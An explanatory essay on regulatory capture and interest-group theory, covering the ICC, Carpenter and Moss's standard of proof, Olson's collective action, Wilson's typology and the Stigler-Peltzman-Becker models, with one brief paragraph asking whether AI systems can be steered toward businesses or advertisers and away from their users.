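# Regulatory Capture and Its Counterpart in AI: How an Agent Comes to Serve Its Best-Organized Principal

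## What regulatory capture is and what it takes to show it

Regulatory capture is the process by which a public agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, or some other organized group, instead of the public. Political scientists and economists developed the idea, but most people encounter it as an accusation made after a bank failure, an oil spill or a mine explosion.

American railroad regulation shows how an agency can drift toward the industry it regulates. In the 1880s the railroads charged many farmers exorbitant rates to carry their crops and gave some shippers better terms than others. States passed laws against this, the Supreme Court struck them down, and in 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to regulate railroads nationally. *The Marasmus of the ICC*, by the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1952), traces what happened next (marasmus is a medical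 word for wasting away). Until the First World War the Commission drew its support from the farmers and shippers who had demanded it, while the railroads fought it in court. That support then faded. The shippers lost interest once the Commission had ended the worst abuses, farmers lost political weight as the cities grew, and the presidents of the 1920s had little enthusiasm for restrictive regulation. Meanwhile, the railroads had decided that it was wiser to accept the Commission than to fight it. An agency needs somebody to defend its budget and powers, and the Commission relied more and more on the railroads. By the 1940s their spokesmen were praising it warmly, and a lawyer for one of the regulated interests had written a book to show how well it did its work.

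In economic terms, the Commission was an agent, meaning a person or body that is supposed to act for others. A principal is anyone on whose behalf, or under whose influence, an agent acts. An agent can have several, and the ICC had five: farmers, shippers, railroads, Congress and the general public. A railroad company could gain or lose a fortune on a single rate decision, so a lawyer at every hearing was worth the money. Economists call a small group whose members each have a lot riding on a decision a concentrated interest. The families who paid slightly more for bread because freight cost more were a diffuse interest, a very large group whose members each lose very little, however large the total loss. Few of them would ever learn what the Commission had decided. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of political organization on this difference in the 1960s. Concentrated interests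 tend to prevail, but not always. Engstrom (2013) points out in *Corralling Capture* that diffuse interests often do quite well in politics and that concentrated ones sometimes lose spectacularly. The farmers' victory in 1887 is an example.

### Two accounts of why governments regulate

For most of the Commission's life, people usually explained its existence with the public-interest theory, which holds that markets sometimes fail, the public demands a remedy, and the government supplies one. The textbook failures are natural monopoly, where fixed costs are so high that only one firm can sensibly serve a market, and external costs, such as pollution, which fall on people outside the transaction (Texas Politics, *Public Interest Theory and Market Failure*).

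The capture theory holds instead that organized groups obtain regulation, or take hold of it later, for their own benefit. Huntington's article was an early statement of it. In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein extended the argument to independent commissions in general. In the 1960s the historian Gabriel Kolko went further, arguing that big business had promoted the reforms of the Progressive Era to restrain smaller rivals. The historian Maury Klein, quoted by MasterResource, judged Kolko's version "pretty thoroughly demolished". The worry about capture is much older than the word. *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture* (Novak, 2014) shows that earlier generations of American reformers knew private interests could corrupt public institutions, and designed their regulatory schemes partly to prevent it.

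The legal scholar Richard Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, judged both theories inadequate. Regulation was not concentrated in monopolized industries and those with large external costs, as it would be if governments regulated to correct market failures. Airlines, trucking, taxis and stock brokerage were all heavily regulated, though few economists could name a failure in those markets that called for it. Posner also noted that no one had explained how the public's idea of its own interest becomes a statute.

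Posner also criticized the theory that an agency starts out serving the public and is later captured by its industry. He argued that an industry strong enough to capture a regulator should have been strong enough to stop Congress from creating it. The theory also makes no prediction when one agency regulates rival industries, as the ICC did with railroads, truckers and barge lines. And it fits the ICC's early history poorly. The railroads supported the 1887 act, which forbade the price discrimination that was undermining their cartels, and a 1906 law later let the Commission cap their rates. Farmers may have wanted the 1887 act too, for different reasons. Economists soon moved to a version that George Stigler had proposed in 1971, in which industries obtain regulation in exchange for political support.

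### The definition and the standard of proof

With so many versions in circulation, people could use "capture" for nearly any decision that pleased a business. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, tried to fix the meaning. For them regulatory capture is the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The turning can happen in the law itself or in the way officials apply it. "Industry" is shorthand here, since a labor union or an activist group could do the same. From the definition they draw a standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should supply:

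- a statement of what the public interest requires in the case at hand, definite enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that public interest and toward the interest of the industry;
- action by the industry in deliberate pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Each of these is harder than it sounds. Carpenter and Moss ask the accuser to pick a measure of the public interest and defend it, but leave open whether that measure should be the repeated choices of democratic majorities or the calculations of welfare economics. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, describes the other difficulties in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review. Anyone can observe lobbying, but measuring its influence requires knowing what the regulator would have done without it, which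 nobody can observe. Suppose an industry persuades a regulator to replace a planned rule costing tens of billions of dollars with one costing a few billion. The industry is better off than it would have been under the original rule, but still billions worse off than with no rule. If the original rule would have cost far more than it was worth, the public may have lost nothing.

The test excludes even a famous piece of evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the ICC's abolition. He wrote that its supervision was almost entirely nominal and that it would take the railroads' view more as it grew older, so it was wiser "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Carpenter and Moss argue that the letter proves only that one interested observer expected capture. Huntington's account has a similar gap.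 He documents a shift and a motive for it, but much of the movement he describes came from the Commission itself, which was looking for allies.

Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline fares and routes for four decades, the closest thing to a proven American case of capture. According to the Library of Congress (2022), a Senate subcommittee concluded in the 1970s that the law behind the Board no longer served the public. In 1975 the Board experimented with letting charter airlines compete and letting American Airlines discount its fares by up to 45 percent, and in 1978 Congress passed the law that ended the Board's control. The harm to travelers is unusually clear, but Carpenter and Moss still find it hard to prove the airlines' part in the policy.

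North Carolina's dental board offers clearer evidence of a profession's influence on its regulator. Most of the board's members are dentists. When spas and shopping centers began to whiten teeth for less than dentists charged, dentists complained, according to WFAE's *Dentists Have No Right To Limit Who Can Whiten Your Teeth* (2015). The board sent out at least 47 cease-and-desist letters, by Courthouse News's count. No statute authorized the letters and no disinterested official reviewed them, according to *North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission*, from the advocacy group Public Citizen. The FTC, the federal competition agency, ordered the board to stop, and the Supreme Court sided with the FTC in 2015. The Court was deciding a question of antitrust law, and a defender of the board could still argue that customers are safer with a dentist, but the profession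 clearly had a hand in the policy.

The political scientist Philip Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, calls Carpenter and Moss's definition exceptionally demanding. He complains that some contributors to their own book relax it, inferring capture from an industry's influence without saying what the public interest was. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss real cases, but they think false alarms are the more common mistake. Engstrom gives a reason to take the missed cases seriously. Researchers mostly study published rules, which agencies make in the open, but a decision not to prosecute a firm leaves little trace and courts rarely review it, so any undetected capture is likely to be in decisions of that kind.

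### Strong and weak capture

Capture also comes in degrees, and the degree determines the remedy. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* expresses the distinction arithmetically. If a regulation has benefits *B* and costs *K*, and capture inflicts a loss *C*, the public gains *B* − *K* without capture and *B* − *K* − *C* with it. Capture is weak as long as the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong once *C* is larger than *B* − *K*. (The paper also allows for a minimum gain, below which a society would not bother to regulate.) For example, a safety rule might bring benefits of $100 million at a cost of $60 million. If the industry gets it diluted so that the public loses $15 million, the rule is still worth $25 million and the capture is weak. If the public loses $50 million, the loss exceeds the rule's $40 million net benefit and the capture is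 strong.

Whether capture is strong therefore depends on how valuable the rule was to begin with, as well as on how far the regulator favors the industry. A rule whose benefits barely exceed its costs can become harmful after one small favor, while a very valuable rule can still do more good than harm under a regulator who leans heavily toward the industry.

The remedy for strong capture is to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely, while weak capture calls for repairing the agency and keeping the rule. Abolition makes sense for regulation that keeps competitors out, which was the main worry of Stigler's generation. Carpenter and Moss think that corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, has since become more common. Deregulation is a poor remedy for that, since it gives the firms the rest of what they wanted. Carpenter and Moss suspect that some weak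 capture exists almost everywhere and that strong capture is rare, but by their own standard this still needs to be shown agency by agency.

### What else looks like capture

Capture is one of several possible explanations when a regulator fails and the industry profits. After a disaster, people often treat that outcome as proof of capture.

Weak enforcement can result from a shortage of money rather than capture. An agency with too few inspectors misses violations even if the industry has no influence over it. Center for Progressive Reform's *Shining Light on Regulatory Capture* gives the example of the federal offshore drilling agency, which lacked trained specialists and came to rely on the oil companies. Procedural requirements can also weaken an agency. Center for Progressive Reform's *Old and New Capture* describes dozens that Congress, presidents and courts have added over thirty years,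 enough to hinder even regulators who are fully committed to the public. In these cases, the question is who wanted the budget cut or the extra procedure. If the industry lobbied for it in order to weaken enforcement, that supports the case for capture.

Regulators also make honest mistakes. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many of them made decisions that harmed the public, but ProMarket notes that there was no evidence that they did so knowingly or for pay; they seem to have believed the decisions were good. For Carpenter and Moss, a shared belief counts as capture only if it harmed the public and the firms set out to spread it for their own gain. This is hard to show when the belief was widespread.

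Lax enforcement may also come from political leaders. In American mining, lawmakers tend to tighten the rules after an accident that makes the news, and critics see the laxity in between as capture. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, in a chapter that Moss and Carpenter summarize, found that political appointees measurably affected enforcement beyond the industry's influence, and that public attention to mine safety also mattered. Voters who elect a government friendly to business may get the enforcement they chose. In that case, more honest inspectors would change little, because they would receive the same orders.

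The last possibility is that the industry and the public wanted the same thing. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of broadcast frequencies, and later writers treated this as a classic favor to the existing stations, which escaped new competition. When David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record, they found almost no evidence of capture. Engineers had feared interference from new channels, manufacturers had feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs had not wanted to give up frequencies. The broadcasters were split, and some of them were the strongest supporters of expansion. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note more generally that a regulation can serve an industry and the public at once, so a benefit to the industry does not establish a loss to anyone else.

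A regulator can therefore be lax because it lacks money, makes mistakes or follows orders, without being captured. A captured regulator can also be strict, as the letters to the teeth whiteners suggest.

The same question arises for AI systems that serve millions of scattered users, because other parties often pay for and shape these systems: businesses that build products on them, advertisers, and the people whose ratings developers use in training. Like a charge of regulatory capture, a claim that one of these parties turns a system away from its users has to be shown case by case.

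## Why small groups with large stakes organize better than the public

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to pursue it, though many political scientists of the mid-twentieth century had assumed they would. Even if every member of a large group wants the same thing, each may have good reason to do nothing about it. His argument explains why an industry with a handful of firms usually has a lobby and its millions of customers usually do not.

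### Olson's argument

Suppose a government sets a minimum price for sugar. Every grower can then sell at the higher price, including those who gave nothing to the campaign for it. Economists call a benefit like this a public good, or in Olson's writing also a "collective good", because once anyone in a group has it, nobody can practically keep it from the rest. A public good for one group can harm another, as the minimum price does by making sugar more expensive for everyone who buys it.

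Each grower compares what a contribution to the campaign costs him with what he personally gets back from it. He bears the whole cost, while the benefit is spread over all the growers. He also benefits from what the others give, even if he is a free rider, someone who gives nothing himself. One grower among thousands loses nothing by free riding, because the campaign will succeed or fail regardless of his dues.

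Olson expressed the comparison as an inequality. Let *V* be the value of the rule to the whole group, *C* the cost of obtaining it, and *F* the fraction of the value that goes to one member. That member will pay for the campaign alone if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*. If members benefit equally, the rule has to be worth more than three times its cost in a group of three, and more than a million times its cost in a group of a million. Members could share the cost instead, but a large group has to bring more people into the agreement, and it must pay to find them, bargain with them and run an organization before it wins anything.

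Olson sorted groups by how these sums come out:

- In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough to pay for everything.
- In an intermediate group, no member does, but there are few enough members that they notice when one of them fails to pay. They may or may not reach an agreement.
- In a latent group, there are so many members that nobody notices whether any one of them pays.

Olson argued that people will not contribute just because they see that the campaign would collapse if everyone reasoned like this. He compared them to farmers, who would all earn more if they all grew less. No farmer cuts his own harvest, because the price would fall anyway and he would have less to sell. Olson also pointed out that no major modern state has managed to live on voluntary contributions, despite the patriotism it can call on.

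### A $100 million example

Suppose a rule would move $100 million from 50 million people to five firms, so that each person loses $2 and each firm gains $20 million. A lobbying campaign costs $1 million and has a 10 percent chance of deciding the matter. The campaign is worth $2 million to each firm, which is 10 percent of its $20 million gain. A campaign against the rule is worth only 20 cents to each citizen, which is 10 percent of the $2 loss. Any one firm would therefore pay for the whole campaign and expect to come out $1 million ahead.

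The two sides have the same total at stake. It would be worth it for the public to spend $10 million on a campaign against the rule, which would cost 2 cents each if everybody shared the bill. But a citizen who sends in money gets almost none of the benefit. If the chance of success rises in proportion to spending, each extra dollar raises it by one ten-millionth. That dollar returns $2 to a firm and a tiny fraction of a cent to a citizen. Even finding out that the rule exists would take most people more than 20 cents' worth of time.

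The firms have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a second $1 million would raise the chance of success by another 4 percentage points. That increase is worth $4 million to the industry but only $800,000 to any one firm, so no firm will spend the money alone. Small groups therefore also tend to lobby less than would be best for them. If one firm is much larger than the others, it tends to pay most of the bill while they ride free, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

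### How some large groups organize

Labor unions, doctors and farmers all had powerful lobbies when Olson was writing, although each group was large. Olson argued that their organizations offered selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that each person receives depending on whether they contribute. Unions could make membership a condition of a job, and many states required lawyers to join the bar association. Doctors benefited from the American Medical Association's lobbying whether or not they joined, but members also got its journal and help in defending malpractice suits. Olson saw the lobbying as a by-product of organizations that people had joined for other reasons.

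The Farm Bureau comes closest to a test of this idea. From 1914 the federal government helped pay for county agents, who taught farmers better methods, and many states required a county to form a farmers' association, called a Farm Bureau, before it could have an agent. Members got priority for the agent's time. The national federation had 466,000 members in 1921. Critics then objected to public money supporting a lobby, and an agreement limited what the agents could do for the Bureau. Membership fell to 163,000 by 1933, even though the Bureau was helping to pass laws that farmers liked. It began to recover when the New Deal put county agents in charge of farm subsidies. We would expect this pattern if farmers had joined for the agent rather than the lobbying. But farm incomes also collapsed after 1920, so some members may have left because they could not afford the dues.

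Consumers and taxpayers had no organization of this kind, and Olson counted them among the "forgotten groups". A single industry is usually a small group, but Olson saw business as a whole as a large one, with the same free-rider problem as any other. Particular industries had won tariffs and tax loopholes, while business as a whole had failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare laws. Capture should therefore be most likely on narrow questions that matter a great deal to one industry. Stigler later built the advantage of small groups into his theory of regulation.

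### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Olson's argument is about who organizes, but the outcome also depends on who opposes them. According to Contemporary Thinkers' page on *The Politics of Regulation*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson thought economists' theories of capture were misguided, and in the late 1970s he sent some of his students into regulatory agencies to test them. The project led to the book, published in 1980. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated on a few or spread over many.

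| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: workplace safety rules, with unions against employers | Client politics: airline fares under the Civil Aeronautics Board |
| **Benefits spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics: the 1966 law on car safety | Majoritarian politics: the creation of Social Security in 1935 |

Capture is most likely under client politics, where the beneficiaries organize and the people who pay do not. The $100 million rule is an example. Interest-group politics produces open conflict, because each side has a lobby watching the other. Majoritarian politics involves little lobbying, and the result depends mostly on public opinion and the parties. Under entrepreneurial politics, the side that would lose is organized, so usually nothing happens, but reform follows when someone mobilizes the public.

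A policy can move from one kind of politics to another. On Huntington's account, railroad regulation did so as farmers and shippers withdrew their support. Repeal also changes the politics, because it reverses a rule's costs and benefits. Passing the $100 million rule is client politics, but repealing it would save millions of people $2 each and cost five firms $20 million each, so a captured regulation is hard to remove.

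Groups other than businesses can benefit too. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013) reprints a passage in which Wilson reasoned that if airlines try to capture their regulator, professors will try to capture the National Science Foundation.

Wilson's table is easier to apply once the outcome is known, but anyone using it to predict capture has to classify the case beforehand. In *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter for policy students, the political scientist Charles Cameron replaces Wilson's categories with the simpler question of whether each side has an effective organization. His reason is that politics itself helps to determine who bears the costs of a program. He also concedes that trade policy could go in several of the table's boxes.

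### Do larger groups really do worse?

Olson wrote that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". Many scholars have disputed this. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell (1988) argued that it doesn't hold for benefits like clean air, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. A larger group has more people who might pay for such a benefit, and each of them gains no less from it.

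Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, went further. In their model several groups compete for a prize, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Part of the prize, *P*, is something every member of the winning group enjoys in full. The rest, *M*, has to be divided among the group's *N* members. Each member of the winning group receives

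λ*P* + (1 − λ)*M*/*N*

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the part that everyone enjoys. The other important quantity is α, which measures how quickly effort becomes harder to give. If α is 0, a person's hundredth hour of campaigning costs no more than the first. If α is 1, doubling the hours someone gives doubles the cost of the next one.

Let θ be the fraction of a member's reward that comes from the undivided part. Esteban and Ray prove that a group's chance of winning rises with its size whenever θ is at least 1 − α. If α is greater than 1, larger groups always have the better chance, even when they must divide the whole prize, because a hundred people giving an hour each find it much easier than ten people giving ten hours each. The model guarantees Olson's result for groups of every size only when α and λ are both 0. But even when larger groups win more often, their members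 end up with less each if they must divide the whole prize.

Volunteers find each additional hour harder to give, so α is likely to be high for a movement that relies on them. A firm with easy access to credit can spend its hundredth dollar almost as easily as its first. Esteban and Ray therefore expect narrow lobbies in fights over tariffs and taxes, where groups compete mainly with money. Contests over regulation often follow the same pattern.

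The $100 million rule shows where their model and Olson's argument differ. If α were 1 for both sides, each of the 50 million citizens would give 2 cents for every $200,000 that each of the five firms gave, and the two sides would be equally likely to win. But the model assumes that the first bit of effort costs nothing, and it leaves out the cost of organizing. In practice, people rarely mail in 2 cents, and someone has to tell 50 million people about the rule and collect the money. Olson's argument is strongest where nobody has covered those costs, since large numbers are an advantage once they are covered.

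Laboratory experiments have tested free riding more directly. In the usual design, each person receives some money and can keep it or put it into a common pot. If each dollar in the pot pays 30 cents to every member of a group of four, it produces $1.20 but returns only 30 cents to the giver. A selfish player therefore gives nothing, although the group would earn the most if everyone gave everything. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) found that larger groups did worse when each member's return fell as the group grew, but that size alone made no difference. *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) compared groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. At a return of 30 cents, the groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the best possible outcome than the smaller groups. At 75 cents, size made no significant difference.

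Later experiments had similar results. *Group Size and the (In)efficiency of Pure Public Good Provision* reports an online experiment in which 1,110 members of the general public played a public goods game in groups of 10, 40 and 100. Making the group ten times larger raised efficiency by 10 percent. Penalties for free riders, a kind of selective incentive, also work in larger groups. Xu, Cadsby and colleagues (2021) let players punish one another and found that this helped groups of 40 more than groups of 4, as long as each member's return stayed the same.

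These results refute the claim that size alone defeats cooperation, but they are less informative about the $100 million rule. The games hold the return per person constant, so the total benefit grows with the group, whereas the public's $100 million comes to only $2 each because it is split among so many people. The players also know that the game exists, and contributing takes them no effort beyond the money.

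Field evidence is also mixed. Agrawal and Goyal (2001), in *Group Size and Collective Action*, studied 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that guard their forests collectively. Medium-sized villages did better than small or large ones.

### Why consumers and environmentalists sometimes win

In 1965, the year Olson's book appeared, the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the American car industry. Congress passed a car safety law the next year and a strong Clean Air Act in 1970. Both laws gave small benefits to many people and imposed heavy costs on a few large companies. Their passage is hard to explain if diffuse interests cannot organize.

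The public can influence politicians partly because people can vote without organizing. Olson thought voting takes so little effort that many people do it without weighing what they gain. He quoted Samuel Johnson's remark that the English would not pay twenty shillings to restore their exiled royal family, but would vote to do so by a large majority if a vote were enough. A politician who expects the public to care about an issue at the next election can therefore gain from acting on it.

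Such a politician is one kind of political entrepreneur, a person who gains votes, fame or a career by taking up a cause on behalf of others. The entrepreneur has a large personal stake in an interest that is spread thinly across many people. Cameron gives the example of Henry Waxman, a congressman who helped people with rare diseases to organize. Drug companies had neglected these diseases because the markets were too small, and Congress eventually agreed to subsidize drugs for them. In an appendix added in 1971, Olson accepted that entrepreneurs matter, but he argued that they still need selective incentives to build a lasting organization for a large group.

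Crises help the public by giving people information they would never have looked for. Demos' *Good Rules* traces some of America's first workplace safety laws to the Triangle shirt factory fire of 1911. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred people, and Congress passed a much stronger drug law the following year. Cameron observes that the best tactic for opponents of new rules after a disaster is to delay, usually by calling for more study, because the public's attention soon moves on.

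Industry also helped win some victories. After 1977, federal law in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from the smoke, even if they burned low-sulfur coal. Environmental groups supported the requirement, and so did producers of high-sulfur coal, who would otherwise have lost customers. Other supporters of these movements act on principle, and Olson acknowledged that his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic and religious groups.

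If these replies can explain any public victory by pointing to an entrepreneur, a disaster or a moral cause, then no victory counts as evidence against Olson's theory. The theory is easier to test on what happens after a law passes. A movement can win a statute in a few months of public anger, but an agency then spends decades writing the detailed rules and enforcing them. The regulated firms have a reason to follow every decision, while most of the people who demanded the law have gone back to their own affairs. If Olson is right, diffuse interests should do much better in Congress just after a scandal than in the agency ten years later.

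## Regulation as something bought with political support: Stigler, Peltzman and Becker

Olson explained which groups manage to organize. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler asked what an organized industry wants from the government and what it gives in return. An earlier study had prompted the question. Economists had long assumed that state commissions kept electricity prices down, but according to Chicago Booth, the university's business school, nobody had checked before 1962. That year Stigler and Claire Friedland found no evidence that regulation helped consumers by lowering prices, as Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues recall in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2021). The finding led Stigler to ask why such regulation existed and why it lasted.

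Stigler's answer was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A government can force people to act against their will, which no firm can do. It can tax them, forbid a sale or decide who may enter a trade. Industries would like to use that power and politicians need support, so he analyzed regulation as an exchange between them.

### What an industry buys and what it pays

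Stigler listed four things that an industry may want:

- Subsidies. By 1968 the domestic airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" money, some of it for flights that carried no mail.
- Control over new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new trunk airline since 1938, the year Congress created it.
- Curbs on substitutes and help for complements, meaning the products that customers buy instead of the industry's own or along with it. Butter producers want the government to hold back margarine and encourage bread.
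- Price fixing. Keeping out new firms may not be enough, because the existing ones can still compete. A licensed trucking company can put more trucks on the road, and rates will fall unless the government sets them.

Stigler thought most industries would prefer the other benefits to cash. In his day the government limited imports of foreign oil, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year. A direct payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the oil industry as the limits, but new refiners would have entered the business to claim a share, leaving the existing ones with less.

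In this market, a political party supplies regulation in exchange for votes and resources from the industry, such as campaign contributions, help with fundraising and jobs for party workers. Stigler suspected that so many politicians are lawyers because an industry can reward them indirectly by hiring their law firms, whereas it would have to bribe a legislator who was a doctor.

Politicians grant industries' demands because of how elections work. Voters elect a representative to decide hundreds of questions, rather than choosing on each one as a shopper chooses products. Stigler imagined a representative who refuses the demands of ten large industries. The refusals save many people a few dollars each, but those people will hardly notice, while all ten industries will work to elect someone else.

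The industry doesn't get everything it wants. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they tend to receive more than their share of the benefits. The smallest oil refiners got import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day, while the largest got 3.8 percent. Outsiders also influence the outcome, for example when a town resists the closing of an unprofitable railroad line. And a party that demands too much in return for its favors may lose office to one that demands less.

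On this view, blaming officials is pointless. Stigler wrote that criticizing the Interstate Commerce Commission for favoring the railroads made as much sense as criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries. Getting a different Commission would require changing its political support and what its members gained by serving the carriers.

### Stigler's two tests

Stigler first tested the theory on trucks. By the early 1930s every state limited their weight. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Stigler ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each variable while holding the others constant, to see whether the limits followed these interests. He used three variables for each state:

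- the number of trucks on farms for every 1,000 agricultural workers;
- the average distance that railroads carried freight, since railroads with long hauls had less to fear from trucks;
- the percentage of highways with a high-quality surface, since heavy trucks would do more damage to poor roads.

All three variables had the effect Stigler predicted. For four-wheel trucks, they explained half of the variation among the 48 states, and each additional 100 miles in the average railroad haul was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, they explained only a quarter of the variation, and the effect of road quality could not be distinguished from chance, although Stigler described all three effects as significant.

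Daniel Carpenter has since pointed out, in an argument summarized by Carrigan and Coglianese, that the same pattern could arise without any influence from the railroads. In a thinly populated state, towns are far apart, so railroads carry freight over longer distances and heavy trucks put fewer people at risk. Legislatures that cared only about safety would therefore allow heavier trucks in the states with long railroad hauls. Stigler's regression did not include population density, so it cannot separate the two explanations. One of his details is harder to explain by safety. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad, although stopping at a second station does not make a truck more dangerous.

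Stigler also tested his theory on occupational licensing, which protects people already in a trade by making it a crime to practice without a license. He expected states to license an occupation earlier where it was larger, and so had more votes, and where more of its members lived in big cities, where they were easier to organize. He tested this separately for eleven occupations, including beauticians and veterinarians, using the year each state first required a license.

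Only nine of Stigler's 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, even by a fairly generous standard, though all nine were in the direction he expected. When he pooled the occupations, living in cities was clearly associated with earlier licensing, but the size of the occupation was not. He admitted that the results were "not robust" and blamed crude data. For barbers, for example, he had to use the 1930 census, although 14 states had been licensing them by 1910.

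Stigler also compared licensed professions with unlicensed ones in 1960. Members of the licensed professions earned more, averaging $8,741 a year against $5,768, although the licenses themselves may have raised their pay. About 40 percent of them worked for an employer, compared with almost 90 percent in the unlicensed professions. He argued that employers who have to pay higher wages have a reason to fight licensing, while scattered customers do not. Veterinary licensing supports this explanation, because veterinarians' customers are mostly livestock farmers, and states with a lot of livestock adopted licensing later.

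Licensing also has a public-interest explanation. Patients and clients often cannot judge a practitioner's skill, and Carrigan and Coglianese note that a license does the most good where many people buy and sell the service. Stigler expected the occupation to be powerful in those same places. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), Carpenter argued that few studies of capture rule out explanations of this kind.

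### Peltzman's model of the price

Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, admired Stigler's theory but doubted that a regulator would serve only one group. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), he assumed that the regulator sets the price that wins it the most political support. Support is a function *M*(*p*, π) of the price *p* and the industry's profit π. It falls as the price rises, because consumers object, and rises with profit, because producers are grateful. The regulator raises the price until a further increase would lose as much support among consumers as it would gain from producers.

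A made-up market shows how this works, with simpler assumptions than Peltzman's. Suppose that customers buy 10 − *p* units when the price is *p* dollars, and that production costs nothing. The industry's profit is then *p*(10 − *p*). Consumer surplus, which is the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, is (10 − *p*)²/2. Let a dollar of profit bring the regulator *w* times as much support as a dollar of consumer surplus:

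*M* = *w* × *p*(10 − *p*) + (10 − *p*)²/2

Support is greatest where a small price rise gains as much from producers as it loses from consumers, which happens when *w*(10 − 2*p*) = 10 − *p*. Solving for the price gives

*p* = 10(*w* − 1)/(2*w* − 1)

| Weight on profit (*w*) | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $50 |
| 2 | $3.33 | $22.20 | $22.20 |
| 5 | $4.44 | $24.70 | $15.40 |
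| No weight on consumers | $5 | $25 | $12.50 |

If the regulator values both groups equally, the price equals the cost of production, which is zero here. As *w* grows, the price approaches the monopoly price of $5 but never reaches it, because a small cut from $5 costs the industry almost nothing. Lowering the price to $4.90 reduces profit by 1 cent and gives consumers about 50 cents. A regulator who cares about consumers even slightly will therefore set the price below $5.

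Peltzman concluded that an industry will do worse under a government-run cartel than under a perfect private one. He also thought regulators would divide consumers and subsidize some at the expense of others if that reduced the opposition. A price below the monopoly level is therefore weak evidence that a regulator is independent, since even a regulator who strongly favors the industry would choose such a price.

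The model also suggests which industries governments will regulate. If the price is already between cost and the monopoly level, a regulator has little support to gain by changing it. The gains are larger in industries close to pure monopoly, such as telephones, and in highly competitive industries, such as trucking and taxis. That would explain why governments regulate many industries with no obvious market failure, a pattern that puzzled Posner.

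Nobody can observe *w*, and any price between cost and the monopoly price fits some value of it, so the price alone cannot show that the theory is right. Peltzman therefore worked out what should happen under the model when conditions change. If an industry's costs rise, the regulator should make consumers bear part of the loss, and if costs fall or demand grows, consumers should share the gain. Regulators should thus favor producers more in depressions and consumers more in good times. He saw some support in Stigler and Friedland's estimates, in which regulation had no effect on electricity prices in 1912 but lowered them by about 10 percent in 1937, after the industry had grown and become more productive for decades.

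### Becker and the cost of waste

In Peltzman's model the regulator weighs the groups against each other. In a 1983 model by Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, the outcome depends mostly on the pressure the groups exert. One group receives a subsidy and the other pays for it through a tax, or a higher price that acts like one. Each group decides how much to spend on political pressure based on what the other is spending. More pressure from the first group raises the subsidy, and more from the second reduces it. They reach a balance when neither would gain by spending more or less.

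Becker focused on deadweight loss, the value that one side loses and nobody gains. In the made-up market, a price of $1 gives the industry $9 and costs consumers $9.50. The 50-cent difference is the value of the units that people no longer buy. The waste grows quickly as the price rises. Raising the price from $4 to $5 brings the industry one more dollar and costs consumers another $5.50.

Consumers would gain $5.50 by preventing that last increase, while the industry would gain only $1 by winning it. As a transfer becomes more wasteful, the losers have more to gain from resisting it and the winners have less to gain from pushing further. Becker concluded that waste limits how much any group can extract, and that competition between groups favors less wasteful methods of transfer. It also favors policies that correct a market failure, because the winners gain more than the losers lose. Useful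 regulation can therefore result from competition among selfish groups, even without public-spirited officials.

Becker also argued that a group needs only to be better organized than its opponents to win political favors. An industry with many free riders can still succeed if the people who pay for those favors are even less organized.

The argument is also weakest here. Consumers have more to gain from fighting a wasteful policy, but if each of them loses $2 and never hears about it, the extra waste may provoke no extra pressure. The oil quotas are an awkward case, since on Stigler's figures they cost consumers twice what they were worth to the industry and the government kept them anyway. Becker could reply that a cash payment would have attracted new refiners and wasted money too. But that reply weakens the prediction, because almost any policy looks efficient if we count the political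 obstacles to a better one.

### The test of deregulation

Within a decade of Stigler's article, Congress had removed much of the regulation that his theory explained best. It deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking and railroads in 1980, and regulators loosened their control of natural gas and telecommunications. If industries obtain regulation to keep out competitors, they should also be able to preserve it.

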